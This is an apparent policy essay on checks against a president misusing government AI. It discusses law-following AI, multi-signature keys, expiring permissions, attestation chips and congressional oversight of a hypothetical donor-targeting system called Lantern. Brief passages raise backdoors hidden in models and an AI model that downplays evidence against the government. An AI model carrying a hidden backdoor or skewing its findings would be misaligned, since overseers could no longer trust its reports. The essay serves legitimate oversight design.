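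No one can tell from one night how much the soldiers' reluctance mattered. Thousands of citizens also stood in the way of troops and vehicles, and the court did not say whether they or the soldiers mattered more. Yoon had kept his plan so secret that many units did not know what they were supposed to do, and machines with vague orders might also have arrived late. He might have been unwilling to order robots to push through a crowd on live television. But a president who had such machines could have planned for them and acted sooner.

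The comparison also assumes that the machines would be loyal to the president. Article 5 of South Korea's constitution requires the armed forces to stay politically neutral, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*. An army could buy machines built to follow that rule.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Law-following AI would refuse illegal orders, even from the president. Its supporters have yet to answer three questions that Forethought lists: which laws the AI must follow, how it should judge whether an action would probably break one, and in which settings the law should require law-following AI.

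In Seoul, the 00:50 order to drag legislators out would have been easy for such a system to judge. Article 77 lets martial law change the powers of the executive and the courts but does not mention the legislature, so soldiers had no authority to remove its members. An order at 01:03 to stay in the grounds without touching anyone would have been much harder to judge, because if the 1955 ruling still applied, martial law was in force until Yoon lifted it.

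Lantern is harder still. Prosecutors may not single people out for their politics, but defendants can rarely prove it. An official could also give the system a list of 5,000 people without telling it that they were all opposition donors. O'Keefe, who has argued for law-following AI, concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them. Using a loophole is legal by definition, so a system that only follows the law cannot be relied on to avoid loopholes.

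Congress could make the system's task easier by writing a few specific bans. For example, a law could forbid any federal AI system to select people for investigation based on their party, donations or religion, and require the system to check every list it receives for such a pattern. Forethought suggests a more modest rule, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to assess.

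A commander cannot depend on a weapon that may misread the law during a battle and refuse a lawful order. The Lawfare article asks whether an enemy could exploit limits that commanders cannot override. For example, if drones never fired near a parliament, an invader might put its headquarters there.

### More than one signature

A dangerous use of AI could require the consent of several officials, so that one loyal person could not authorize it alone. The helicopter pilots in Seoul needed clearance from a different command, which was an unintended version of this rule.

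Suppose each official would refuse a plainly unlawful order 30% of the time and wrongly block a lawful one 2% of the time. If they decide independently and all of them must agree, the chance that at least one refuses rises quickly with the number of officials.

| Signatures required | Unlawful orders blocked | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 4% |
| 3 | 66% | 6% |
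| 5 | 83% | 10% |

Most of this benefit disappears if the president chooses all the signatories for their loyalty. The signatories must also have the right to refuse. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch a missile, but neither officer may refuse a valid order from the president.

Cryptography can enforce the rule by splitting the key that unlocks a system among several officials. In a simple scheme, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each official holds a different point on the line. Any two officials can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. Using a curve instead of a straight line lets the scheme require three or more officials. If more officials hold points than the scheme requires, the agency can still unlock the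 system when one of them is ill.

For Lantern, the best second signatory would probably be a judge, because the president cannot dismiss judges. A secret federal court already reviews intelligence agencies' rules for choosing foreign targets under one large surveillance programme each year. If Lantern had required a judge's signature before accepting new selection criteria, the official with the day 60 instruction would have had to show it to a judge. Waiting for a signature during combat would be too slow for air defence, so the signatories would have to approve the system's rules before the fighting.

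### Limits on what one person commands

Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening, according to Forethought's report on coups. Yoon sent about 1,600 troops from several commands, so he needed the cooperation of several generals as well as the police.

Limiting how many armed machines one person can command could preserve the need for several officers to cooperate. If no officer could direct more than 200 drones, an operation with 2,000 would require ten officers, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. But the limit would achieve nothing if the president could send an order straight to all 2,000. Each drone would therefore have to accept orders only from its own officer, which would make the drones harder to coordinate in a war.

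Forethought also suggests geofencing, or programming weapons not to operate in certain places. A geofence around the legislature would need an exception for a genuine attack, and someone other than the president should control that exception. In the United States, the Capitol Police could do so, since they answer to Congress. South Korea's Assembly had no such force when the national police sealed its gates. Woo Won-shik, the speaker at the time, has since called for the Assembly to have its own security officers, according to Lee (2026), in *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*.

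### Permissions that run out

Woo also argued that Article 77 encouraged the siege. The Assembly can lift martial law, but its approval isn't needed to keep it in force, so a president can maintain it by stopping members from meeting. Six parties proposed an amendment under which martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, so soldiers who blocked the vote would have caused it to lapse. The amendment needed votes from at least 191 of the 286 sitting members. Yoon's former party boycotted a vote on May 7, 2026, and the speaker dropped the bill the next day, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. In November the speaker's successor promised that the Assembly would lead another attempt to revise the constitution (Park (2026), in *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

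Engineers can build the same default into software. For Lantern, it might work like this:

1. Congress passes a law that approves the system until a fixed date.
2. A court office issues a digital permission that is valid for one week.
3. Lantern checks the permission before each search and stops if it has expired.
4. The office renews the permission every week until the approval ends or a judge orders a stop.

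After the last permission expired, Lantern would stop without anyone at the Justice Department having to disobey the Attorney General. Secure websites already rely on certificates that expire, and browsers warn visitors away from a site if its owner has not renewed the certificate.

If the department controlled the software, its programmers could delete the check. Deleting it would be harder if a chip in the server performed it, or if the model ran on the supplier's computers and the supplier could lawfully withhold service. Anthropic has no such power over the models it has delivered to the Pentagon, and Trump's June memorandum opposes letting any company disable AI that the military depends on. Congress would have to settle in the statute whether a supplier may withhold service.

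Expiry also suits some systems better than others. An enemy could jam the renewal of a missile defence system's permission, so when that permission runs out, the system should keep working under the control of human operators. If Lantern stopped by mistake, investigators would lose only a few days.

### Penalties for operators and suppliers

O'Keefe's model for penalties is the Antideficiency Act, which officials take seriously even though no one has been convicted under it. When Congress fails to pass a budget, agencies send hundreds of thousands of employees home, because government lawyers have concluded that letting most of them work would break the Act. An agency that breaks it must report the violation to the president and Congress, and can suspend or dismiss the employee responsible.

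This works best when the lawyers agree on what the law requires. A president who wanted Lantern to continue could promise pardons to the people running it. He would face little risk of prosecution himself, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for their official acts. South Korea could put Yoon on trial, but in the United States the risk would fall mainly on subordinates and companies.

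However, a pardon does not cancel a civil debt. Congress could let people selected by an unapproved system sue its supplier for damages, and could bar the supplier from federal contracts. A company that expected such lawsuits would have a reason to ask for the statute before switching Lantern back on.

The NSA's warrantless surveillance suggests how holding suppliers liable might fail. Customers sued the phone companies that had helped, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity if the government had assured them in writing that the programme was lawful. AI suppliers will want the same protection, and they have a fair argument, because an engineer cannot check a secret legal opinion. A law could accept a court order as a complete defence and treat a letter from the Attorney General only as evidence of good faith.

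### When the president's lawyers disagree with Congress

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually decides what the law means for the executive branch. In 2002 it approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. The department later withdrew its main opinion on torture but decided not to prosecute interrogators who had relied on its advice in good faith. The Lawfare group worries about the growing use of such opinions to protect doubtful conduct, and asks what reforms the constitution would allow.

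If a law-following system treated those opinions as law, the president's lawyers could remove its legal limits by writing a memo. If it followed a committee's interpretation, a few legislators could change an agency's legal duties, which the Supreme Court has ruled out. Judges have to decide, and they can take years. WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-prime minister's charges* reports that almost two years after the event, the justices were still divided nine to three over whether prosecutors had proved the former prime minister's intent.

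Congress can at least choose what an AI system does while a court considers the objection. A system that selects Americans for investigation could pause whenever a judge finds a serious dispute about its legality, since most investigations can wait a few weeks. A system that shoots down missiles should continue running and keep a record. Pausing Lantern would give the president's lawyers a reason to seek a quick ruling instead of delaying.

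### Recognising a valid order

The Lawfare group asks whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, but does not propose a design. The basic tool would be a digital signature. A court would sign each order with a secret key, and the system would check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

The signature would prove who sent the order, but the system would also have to check whether the order was still in force, since a higher court might have just suspended it. An order to stop "political targeting" would need interpretation, so courts should send the system only simple commands, such as stop or resume, with a case number and a date. A judge could explain the details to the people in charge.

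An agency could also block a stop order by cutting the system's connection. The system should therefore have to collect a new signed notice each day confirming that no stop order applies, and pause after a few days without one.

Votes are harder for an AI system to verify than court orders. In Seoul, a system would have had to verify that at least 151 real members had voted, while the president was trying to arrest the speaker who would certify the result. An American system should respond to a vote only once the measure has become law, because a resolution that never reaches the president probably has no legal force. But the archivist who publishes new laws works for the president, so a court should also be able to certify them.

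### A switch in legislators' hands

A shutdown switch held directly by Congress would be dangerous. A foreign government might steal the code and turn off American defences before an attack, or a party leader might disable police systems during an investigation of his allies. The switch would also probably be unconstitutional, because Congress cannot carry out the laws it passes.

Yoon justified martial law by accusing the Assembly of tyranny. His opponents had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials, and the Constitutional Court said this raised concerns that impeachment was being used as political pressure. But it held that he should have responded through the courts and his veto. If a legislature could switch off the executive's AI systems, a president like Yoon would have a better excuse, and sometimes a legitimate complaint.

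The weekly permission is safer because Congress decides in advance and a court office handles the renewals. If Congress wanted a faster power for emergencies, it could let leaders of both parties jointly ask a judge to pause a domestic system immediately. The pause should last only a few days unless the judge extends it. Nobody should be able to use this power to give the system new instructions, because anyone who could redirect Lantern could abuse it as the official did on day 60.

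### Whether the approved system is the one running

All these safeguards fail if the department installs a different version of Lantern. A security chip can help an inspector detect this. When a server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of Lantern's model, instructions and permission check, signs it with a key that never leaves the chip, and sends it to the inspector, who compares it with the approved version's fingerprint.

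An agency with physical control of the server and skilled engineers may be able to tamper with the chip, or run another copy on an undeclared server. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the system hasn't changed since Congress approved it, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor hidden in the model before then. Buying critical systems from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, limits the damage from any one supplier.

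The inspector should not answer to the department that runs the system. The GAO would be a natural choice for Lantern, because checking a system and reporting to Congress is not executing the law, but the GAO would need a clear right to enter the building. Its staff could arrive unannounced, ask an agent at her desk to search for an invented taxpayer, and trace that query to the server that processed it.

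## Whether legislators use the powers they have

Subpoenas, funding bans and refusals to renew an approval only work if legislators want to use them. Even if an inspector proved that Lantern was searching only opposition donors, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee might not read her report, perhaps because he belongs to the president's party or thinks voters in his district care more about petrol prices. Political scientists have collected a good deal of evidence on when legislators do use their powers.

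### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to catch and discourage violations of Congress's goals. In fire-alarm oversight, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions and accuse them of such violations (definitions quoted in the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*).

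McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators are better served by responding to alarms, which are complaints from people an agency has harmed, than by patrolling for problems themselves. They were answering critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it rarely patrolled. A committee on patrol spends much of its time on decisions that nobody minds. With alarms, the people harmed find the problems, and a member who takes up their complaint earns their gratitude.

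A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it, and knows which agency decided. A donor whom Lantern selected would learn only that prosecutors had charged her with, say, a tax offence, and would struggle to find out why agents had looked at her tax return. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must show that the government did not prosecute similar people before a judge will make it open its files. People whom Lantern searched without finding an offence would not know they had been searched. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the agency had monitored them.

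In most fields, interest groups and think tanks tell Congress what individual members miss. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, said in an interview with Henry Farrell that secrecy removes this help, so Congress is "on its own". Congress also lacks this help with any AI system that an agency hides from the public.

A patrol could catch Lantern with little work. Suppose 3% of adults have donated to the opposition, and an auditor picks ten names at random from the people Lantern selected after day 60 and finds all ten in the public register of political donations. If Lantern ignored politics, the chance of that result would be 0.03 to the tenth power, which is less than one in a quadrillion. No single donor could make this comparison, because each knows only her own case. A more careful official might only double the share of donors among the people selected, and the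 auditor would then need a few hundred names to be fairly sure. Checking them would still take only a few days, but someone in Congress has to order the check before anyone has complained.

### Parties and branches

James Madison expected each branch of government to check the others because officials would defend the powers of their own branch. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties had undermined this system. A senator's career depends more on how her party does than on how powerful the Senate is, so she has plenty of reason to weaken a president from the other party but little reason to weaken one from her own. Pildes repeated the argument in a 2007 lecture. According to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, he argued there that competition between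 parties is the central dynamic of government.

If this is right, Congress checks the president mainly under divided government, when another party controls at least one chamber. In a case like Lantern, while the president's party runs Congress, its committee chairs can stop a search of opposition donors, but their party benefits from the search. The members whose donors are under investigation have a strong reason to object but cannot issue a subpoena.

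Reynolds and Maehr tested part of this theory in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (2023). They recorded every House committee hearing and public letter over four years and noted which ones examined the executive branch. Democrats controlled the House throughout, while the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

| House committees | 2019–2020, under Trump | 2021–2022, under Biden |
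|---|---|---|
| Hearings on the executive branch | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of all letters | 63% | 32% |
| Agency officials as a share of witnesses at these hearings | 43% | 51% |

The drop in hearings is modest, especially since committees held fewer hearings of every kind under Biden. Letters to the executive fell by about two-thirds. The pandemic explains some of that, because committees that could not meet in 2020 wrote letters instead. But more than 30% of the oversight letters in 2021 came from the committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol, which focused mostly on Trump. Without them, the Democratic House would have appeared to scrutinize a Democratic president even less. Four years with one change of president are weak evidence by themselves, but Reynolds and Maehr also cite research on House investigations from 1898 to 2014 that found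 the same pattern.

Other findings complicate the party theory. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) argue that committees also have policy reasons to oversee agencies when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, such as revisiting what those agencies did under the previous president. A Democratic Congress might therefore examine the Trump administration's AI systems closely in 2029 even if a Democrat succeeds him, though it might be slower to examine the new administration's. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, studied transcripts of oversight hearings by the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1969 to 2018. From the late 1980s, the committee paid much less attention to what officials were doing and more to the policies in its field. Party control changed several times in those years, so it alone cannot explain such a long decline,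 at least in this committee.

Counting hearings may also understate how much oversight Congress does. Selin (2023) used a broader definition of oversight in *Keeping tabs on the executive* and found that Congress does it far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, although Congress is badly organised to provide it.

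The Republican majorities of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the theory, but they sometimes acted against Trump's officials. They forced the release of the Epstein files and withheld travel money from Hegseth's office. A Republican-controlled Senate committee also wrote the draft rule requiring human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. In each case, members could point to a public scandal, a video or a widely shared fear. They would have much less to point to if a system were secret and harmed only the other party's donors.

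### What legislators gain from investigating

Investigations can hurt a president politically, which gives his opponents a reason to hold them. *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler 2014) compares 3,507 hearings on alleged executive misconduct between 1953 and 2006 with the president's monthly approval ratings. Unpopular presidents attract more investigations, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the damage. To correct for this, the study uses the number of days Congress was in session each month, assuming that a busier calendar affects the president's popularity only by leading to more hearings.

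They estimated that 20 days of such hearings in a month, compared with none, lower the president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. In their model, 86% of a month's loss carries over into the next month, so three months at that pace would lower approval by between six and seven points. Few presidents have faced so many hearings. The assumption about the calendar is also open to doubt, because when Congress is in session it also argues with the president about bills. But the effect appeared both before and after Watergate, and under both unified and divided government.

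Kriner and Schickler also ran an experiment in April 2011, in which 1,167 American adults read invented news stories about President Obama's plans to regulate greenhouse gases. Obama's approval was 48% among those who read only about the plans, and 47% among those who also read that "some political observers" accused him of abusing his powers. Approval was 5.5 points lower than in the first group when the accusation came from a committee led by Republicans, and 8 points lower when it came from one led by his fellow Democrats. The sample was young and included few Republicans, and the experiment measured only immediate reactions. Still, it suggests that an accusation carries more weight when it comes from a committee, and that it can damage a president's approval most when his own party leads that committee.

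The most important result for government AI is in a footnote, where the political scientists report that the 9,761 hearings reviewing the executive's work without alleging misconduct had no effect on the president's approval. Legislators who want to damage a president therefore gain from making an accusation but not from a routine inspection. When the executive uses AI in secret, though, they may need a routine inspection to find grounds for an accusation.

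Investigations may also do less damage to a president whose supporters have already made up their minds, a possibility The Conversation's *Will the House impeachment inquiry of President Donald Trump ultimately have any effect?* raised in 2019. In Gallup polls, Trump's approval rose from 39% that October, early in the inquiry, to 49% in late January, during his Senate trial. A strong economy may have contributed to the rise.

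Legislators get even less reward for secret work. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and nearly all of them thought that oversight was bad and getting worse. She also found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, open and closed combined, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. The intelligence committees ranked last in number of hearings in four of the five years she checked.

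Zegart's explanation is that intelligence work does not win elections. Of more than 25,000 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4% dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Members cannot tell voters what they do on the intelligence committees, and the work brings no money to their districts. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that nobody ever gets a bridge built by serving on these committees. Zegart acknowledges that hearing counts are a crude measure, because a staff member's phone call or an official's fear of a future hearing can stop a bad idea without leaving a trace.

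AI is a more popular issue with politicians than intelligence ever was. Senators compete to lead on it, and Hickenlooper told his party that it could win voters' trust on the issue. But he was referring to voters' worries about companies. A member will find it easier to campaign on making chatbots safer for children than on having read the Justice Department's search instructions.

Even a determined investigation may change little. Paul Light, a scholar of government, studied the 100 most important investigations by Congress and independent commissions between 1945 and 2012. Only five of the 31 House investigations among them had very significant effects, according to Brookings' *How the House should investigate the Trump administration*. In Government Executive's *The Power Of Panels, Probes and Pardons* (2014), Light lists the inquiry into the intelligence agencies that began in 1975 among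 the five investigations with the greatest impact, and the inquiry into Vice President Cheney's energy task force among those with the least.

Until the 1970s Congress largely trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. It acted only after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and by then the CIA and the FBI had been doing so for many years. In January 1975 a Democratic Senate created the Church Committee to investigate, while Gerald Ford, a Republican, was president. Divided government helped, but the vote was 82 to 4, and the committee exposed abuses under Democratic presidents too.

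### What the new majority plans to investigate

On November 3, 2026, Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, enough to control both chambers from January 3, 2027. Trump will still be president, so the United States will have divided government until at least January 2029.

Party leaders say lowering the cost of living comes first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Lawyer up’: Democrats seize Congress, plot ways to rein in Trump*. They also promise many investigations. A poll cited by Outlook India found that more than half of voters considered government corruption crucial to their vote for Congress. Garcia has already sent 12 notices asking recipients to preserve documents.

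| Who | Main subjects | Is government AI included? |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Garcia, House Oversight | The Trump family's business, Jeffrey Epstein, corporate corruption, abuses by immigration agents | Only at the edges, such as his October letter about Trump's use of a chatbot |
| Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez, House Homeland Security | Surveillance of Americans, contracts for political allies | Yes, through surveillance technology |
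| Adam Smith, House Armed Services | Pentagon contracts, the administration's conduct of defence policy | Possibly |
| Hakeem Jeffries, incoming Speaker | Nvidia and the Commerce Department | No, this concerns the company and official favours |

Government use of AI is therefore on the agenda, but mostly as part of other topics. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans*, which draws on conversations with committee staff, has no separate heading for government AI. It does list Elon Musk's government contracts and the Department of Government Efficiency, whose use of AI on federal employees' emails could come up. The tracker kept by Hendrix and Jackson sorts lawmakers' statements about technology under ten headings, including AI companies, data centres and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th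 Congress* predicts that questions about AI will focus on companies' safety, security and privacy practices.

The planned inquiry into DHS comes closest to addressing executive misconduct with AI. Thompson wants to examine whether the department watched Americans for exercising their right to free speech. Biometric Update's *US House Democrats seek records from 12 DHS surveillance vendors* reports that in late November, 27 House Democrats led by Ramirez asked technology companies about their work for DHS. The companies include Palantir, which combines data from many sources, and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. Ramirez says DHS never answered ten of her earlier inquiries.

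Her questions cover contracts, the handling of personal information, and agreements that keep the work secret. Those are sensible places to start, but the answers would not show whom the department searched for, so the committee will also need usage logs and instructions. Trump's November order on contractors may give the White House early notice of such requests.

The inquiry into immigration agents shows how strongly Congress depends on alarms. Garcia says that his committee has flagged more than 1,000 credible abuses, and two American citizens died in Minnesota this year in incidents with immigration officers. Unlike a database query, such incidents leave witnesses, videos and grieving families that can bring them to Congress's attention.

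Budget disputes may draw legislators' attention to military AI. Myers (2026), in *A Democratic Congress could derail major Pentagon plans*, lists the Autonomous Warfare Command among the projects at risk from funding fights and investigations. According to Greenberg Traurig, Smith plans to re-establish his committee's Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee and hear more public testimony from senior officials. That subcommittee would be a natural place to ask how the command's weapons select targets.

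The next two years will test the party theory better than comparing Trump with Biden did, because the same president will face a friendly Congress and then a hostile one. If the theory is right, requests for records about government AI should rise sharply in 2027. But a rise could also have other causes, since agencies are using more AI every month and voters have just asked for more scrutiny. The test also cannot show whether Democrats would question a president of their own party. The most informative sign would be a committee inspecting an AI system that nobody has complained about.

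### Who would do the work

Legislators who are willing to use their powers need staff to do so. Reynolds and Maehr cite research showing that hearings usually increase under divided government, but not in committees with few staff. Congress has lost staff while the amount of executive activity it has to oversee has grown greatly. House committees employed about 2,000 people in 1979 and fewer than 1,200 in 2015. Over the same period, the GAO shrank from about 5,300 employees to about 3,000, and the Congressional Research Service from roughly 850 to 600. Much of the reduction came in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut House committee staff by a third.

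Members also tend to lack expertise. Zegart found that only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, whereas at least a third of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. House rules limit how long members can serve on the Intelligence Committee. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said he needed four of the eight years he was then allowed on the committee to learn the basics. AI systems change much faster than intelligence agencies do, so the models a member first studied would be obsolete before four years had passed.

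Congress once had its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers. In 1988 the office reviewed President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles and warned of a significant chance that the shield's software would fail catastrophically the first time the country needed it in a war. Experts outside the executive were judging complex military software with access to secret information, which is very close to the work Congress needs on AI.

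Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year and had fewer than 200 permanent staff. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Republicans wanted to show that they would cut their own branch's spending first, and some complained that the office's reports took too long or leaned to the left. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. In 2019, the GAO started a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

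O'Keefe proposes a new Congressional AI Research Office to evaluate the systems that agencies want to use. Part of its staff would work for the majority and part for the minority, and a nonpartisan group would serve both. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Its experts would study how an agency built and tested a system, run some tests themselves, and check whether outside testers' results were sound.

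This structure has an advantage over the old office because a minority with its own experts does not have to persuade the chair before anyone examines Lantern, and both parties would lose something if Congress closed the office. The risk is that each side's experts would tell their party what it wanted to hear. The shared staff could reduce that risk by running the basic tests once and giving both parties the same data, so the two sides would argue only about what the results meant.

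The workload looks manageable. If Congress had to review 85 systems a year, which is one in 20 of the AI uses that civilian agencies reported in 2024, an office with 60 experts could spend about 30 weeks of one person's time on each. Hiring the experts would be harder. House rules have capped staff pay at a little over $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. O'Keefe himself doubts that these resources would "wake Congress from its current slumber".

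Fellowships are a quicker way to get help. TechCongress, which Forethought recommends, has placed engineers and other technical experts in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. A fellow can read a test report on her first day, but may wait months for a security clearance and leave soon after getting it. Private donors fund many of these programmes. In 2023 *Politico* reported that a foundation with ties to leading AI companies was funding AI fellows in Congress. Critics worried about the foundation's influence, though the programme denied steering the fellows. Congress could avoid that suspicion by paying fellows itself and keeping the best.

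### Tools that legislators do not control

AI could make up for some of the missing staff. A committee with five investigators could use a model to search a million pages of documents or compare an agency's reports over ten years. In March 2024, the House banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant because the tool might leak data. In September 2025, the House announced that up to 6,000 staff would get a version with stronger protections.

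If a committee uses a commercial model, its questions may pass through the computers of a company that also sells to the executive. Anyone who sees a question such as "Which of these contracts could pay for a search of political donors?" can infer what the committee suspects. In 2017 and 2018, while investigating leaks, the Justice Department secretly obtained phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff from technology companies. Those records showed whom people had contacted and when, but not what they had written. Records of their conversations with an AI model would reveal much more. The Constitution's protection for legislative work might make it unlawful for the executive to demand such records, but members and staff could object only if they knew about the demand.

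A president could also threaten a supplier's other contracts to press it to withdraw its service from Congress. More subtly, a model could play down evidence against the government, either because someone trained it to or because its training produced that tendency by accident, and staff who had stopped reading the documents themselves would not notice.

Congress can run open models, which anyone may download, on its own servers. These are usually somewhat weaker than the best commercial models, but no outsider can see the questions staff ask or switch the models off. For important work, staff could put the same question to models from two companies and read the original documents wherever the answers differ. Staff should also occasionally plant a few known problems in the files to see whether the models find them.

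### Depending less on the majority

More staff will not help if the majority does not want to know about executive misuse of AI. Legislators could make oversight less dependent on the majority by giving the minority more rights or by requiring reviews that start automatically.

| Mechanism | Who starts it | How an unwilling majority could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually the committee's chair | By doing nothing |
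| Request for records by seven members of the House Oversight Committee | The minority | By leaving the members to fight the agency in court |
| Committee of inquiry on the German model | A quarter of the chamber | By outvoting the minority on which witnesses to call, unless the law protects that choice |
| Yearly audit required by law | The calendar | By repealing the law, cutting the auditors' budget or ignoring the report |
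| Expiry date on an AI system's approval | The calendar | By voting to renew it |

Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. After the 2013 election, the two largest parties governed together and the opposition had only a fifth of the seats. The Bundestag temporarily changed its rules so that 120 members were enough. Without this concession, the opposition could not have forced an inquiry, which shows that a right fixed as a share of seats can be lost when the government's majority is largest. In the United States, the minority is rarely that small. Republicans will have 44% of the next Senate, so they could easily reach a threshold of a quarter.

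An opposition could also use minority rights to demand repeated inquiries into trivial matters, each of which would take officials away from their work. A limit of, say, four demands a year would force it to choose the most serious. Rights that bind agencies should be set out in statute, because a House majority can quickly change the chamber's rules, as it did in 2025 when it suspended the time limit for acting on resolutions of inquiry.

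Automatic reviews can outlast the majority that orders them. In March 2006, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, Congress passed a law requiring the Justice Department's inspector general to examine the FBI's use of national security letters. He published his findings a year later, when Democrats controlled Congress and were eager to hold hearings on them. The review was probably easier for Republicans to support because they could not know what it would find or who would be in charge when it appeared.

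A review that legislators must start themselves may never happen. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end each national emergency. Congress ignored this requirement for decades, and some emergencies continued for more than 30 years. Missing a deadline had no consequences, so members had little reason to meet it.

For systems like Lantern, Congress should therefore give the job to auditors who work on a fixed schedule. Each year the GAO could draw a random sample of the people each such system selected, test whether their politics or religion predicted their selection, and send the results to both parties on the same day. The minority could have a right to one public hearing on the results, with witnesses of its choice. House rules already let the minority call witnesses for at least one day, but only once the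 majority has decided to hold a hearing on the subject. Even if the president's party refused to attend, the auditors could explain in public why all ten people in their sample were opposition donors.
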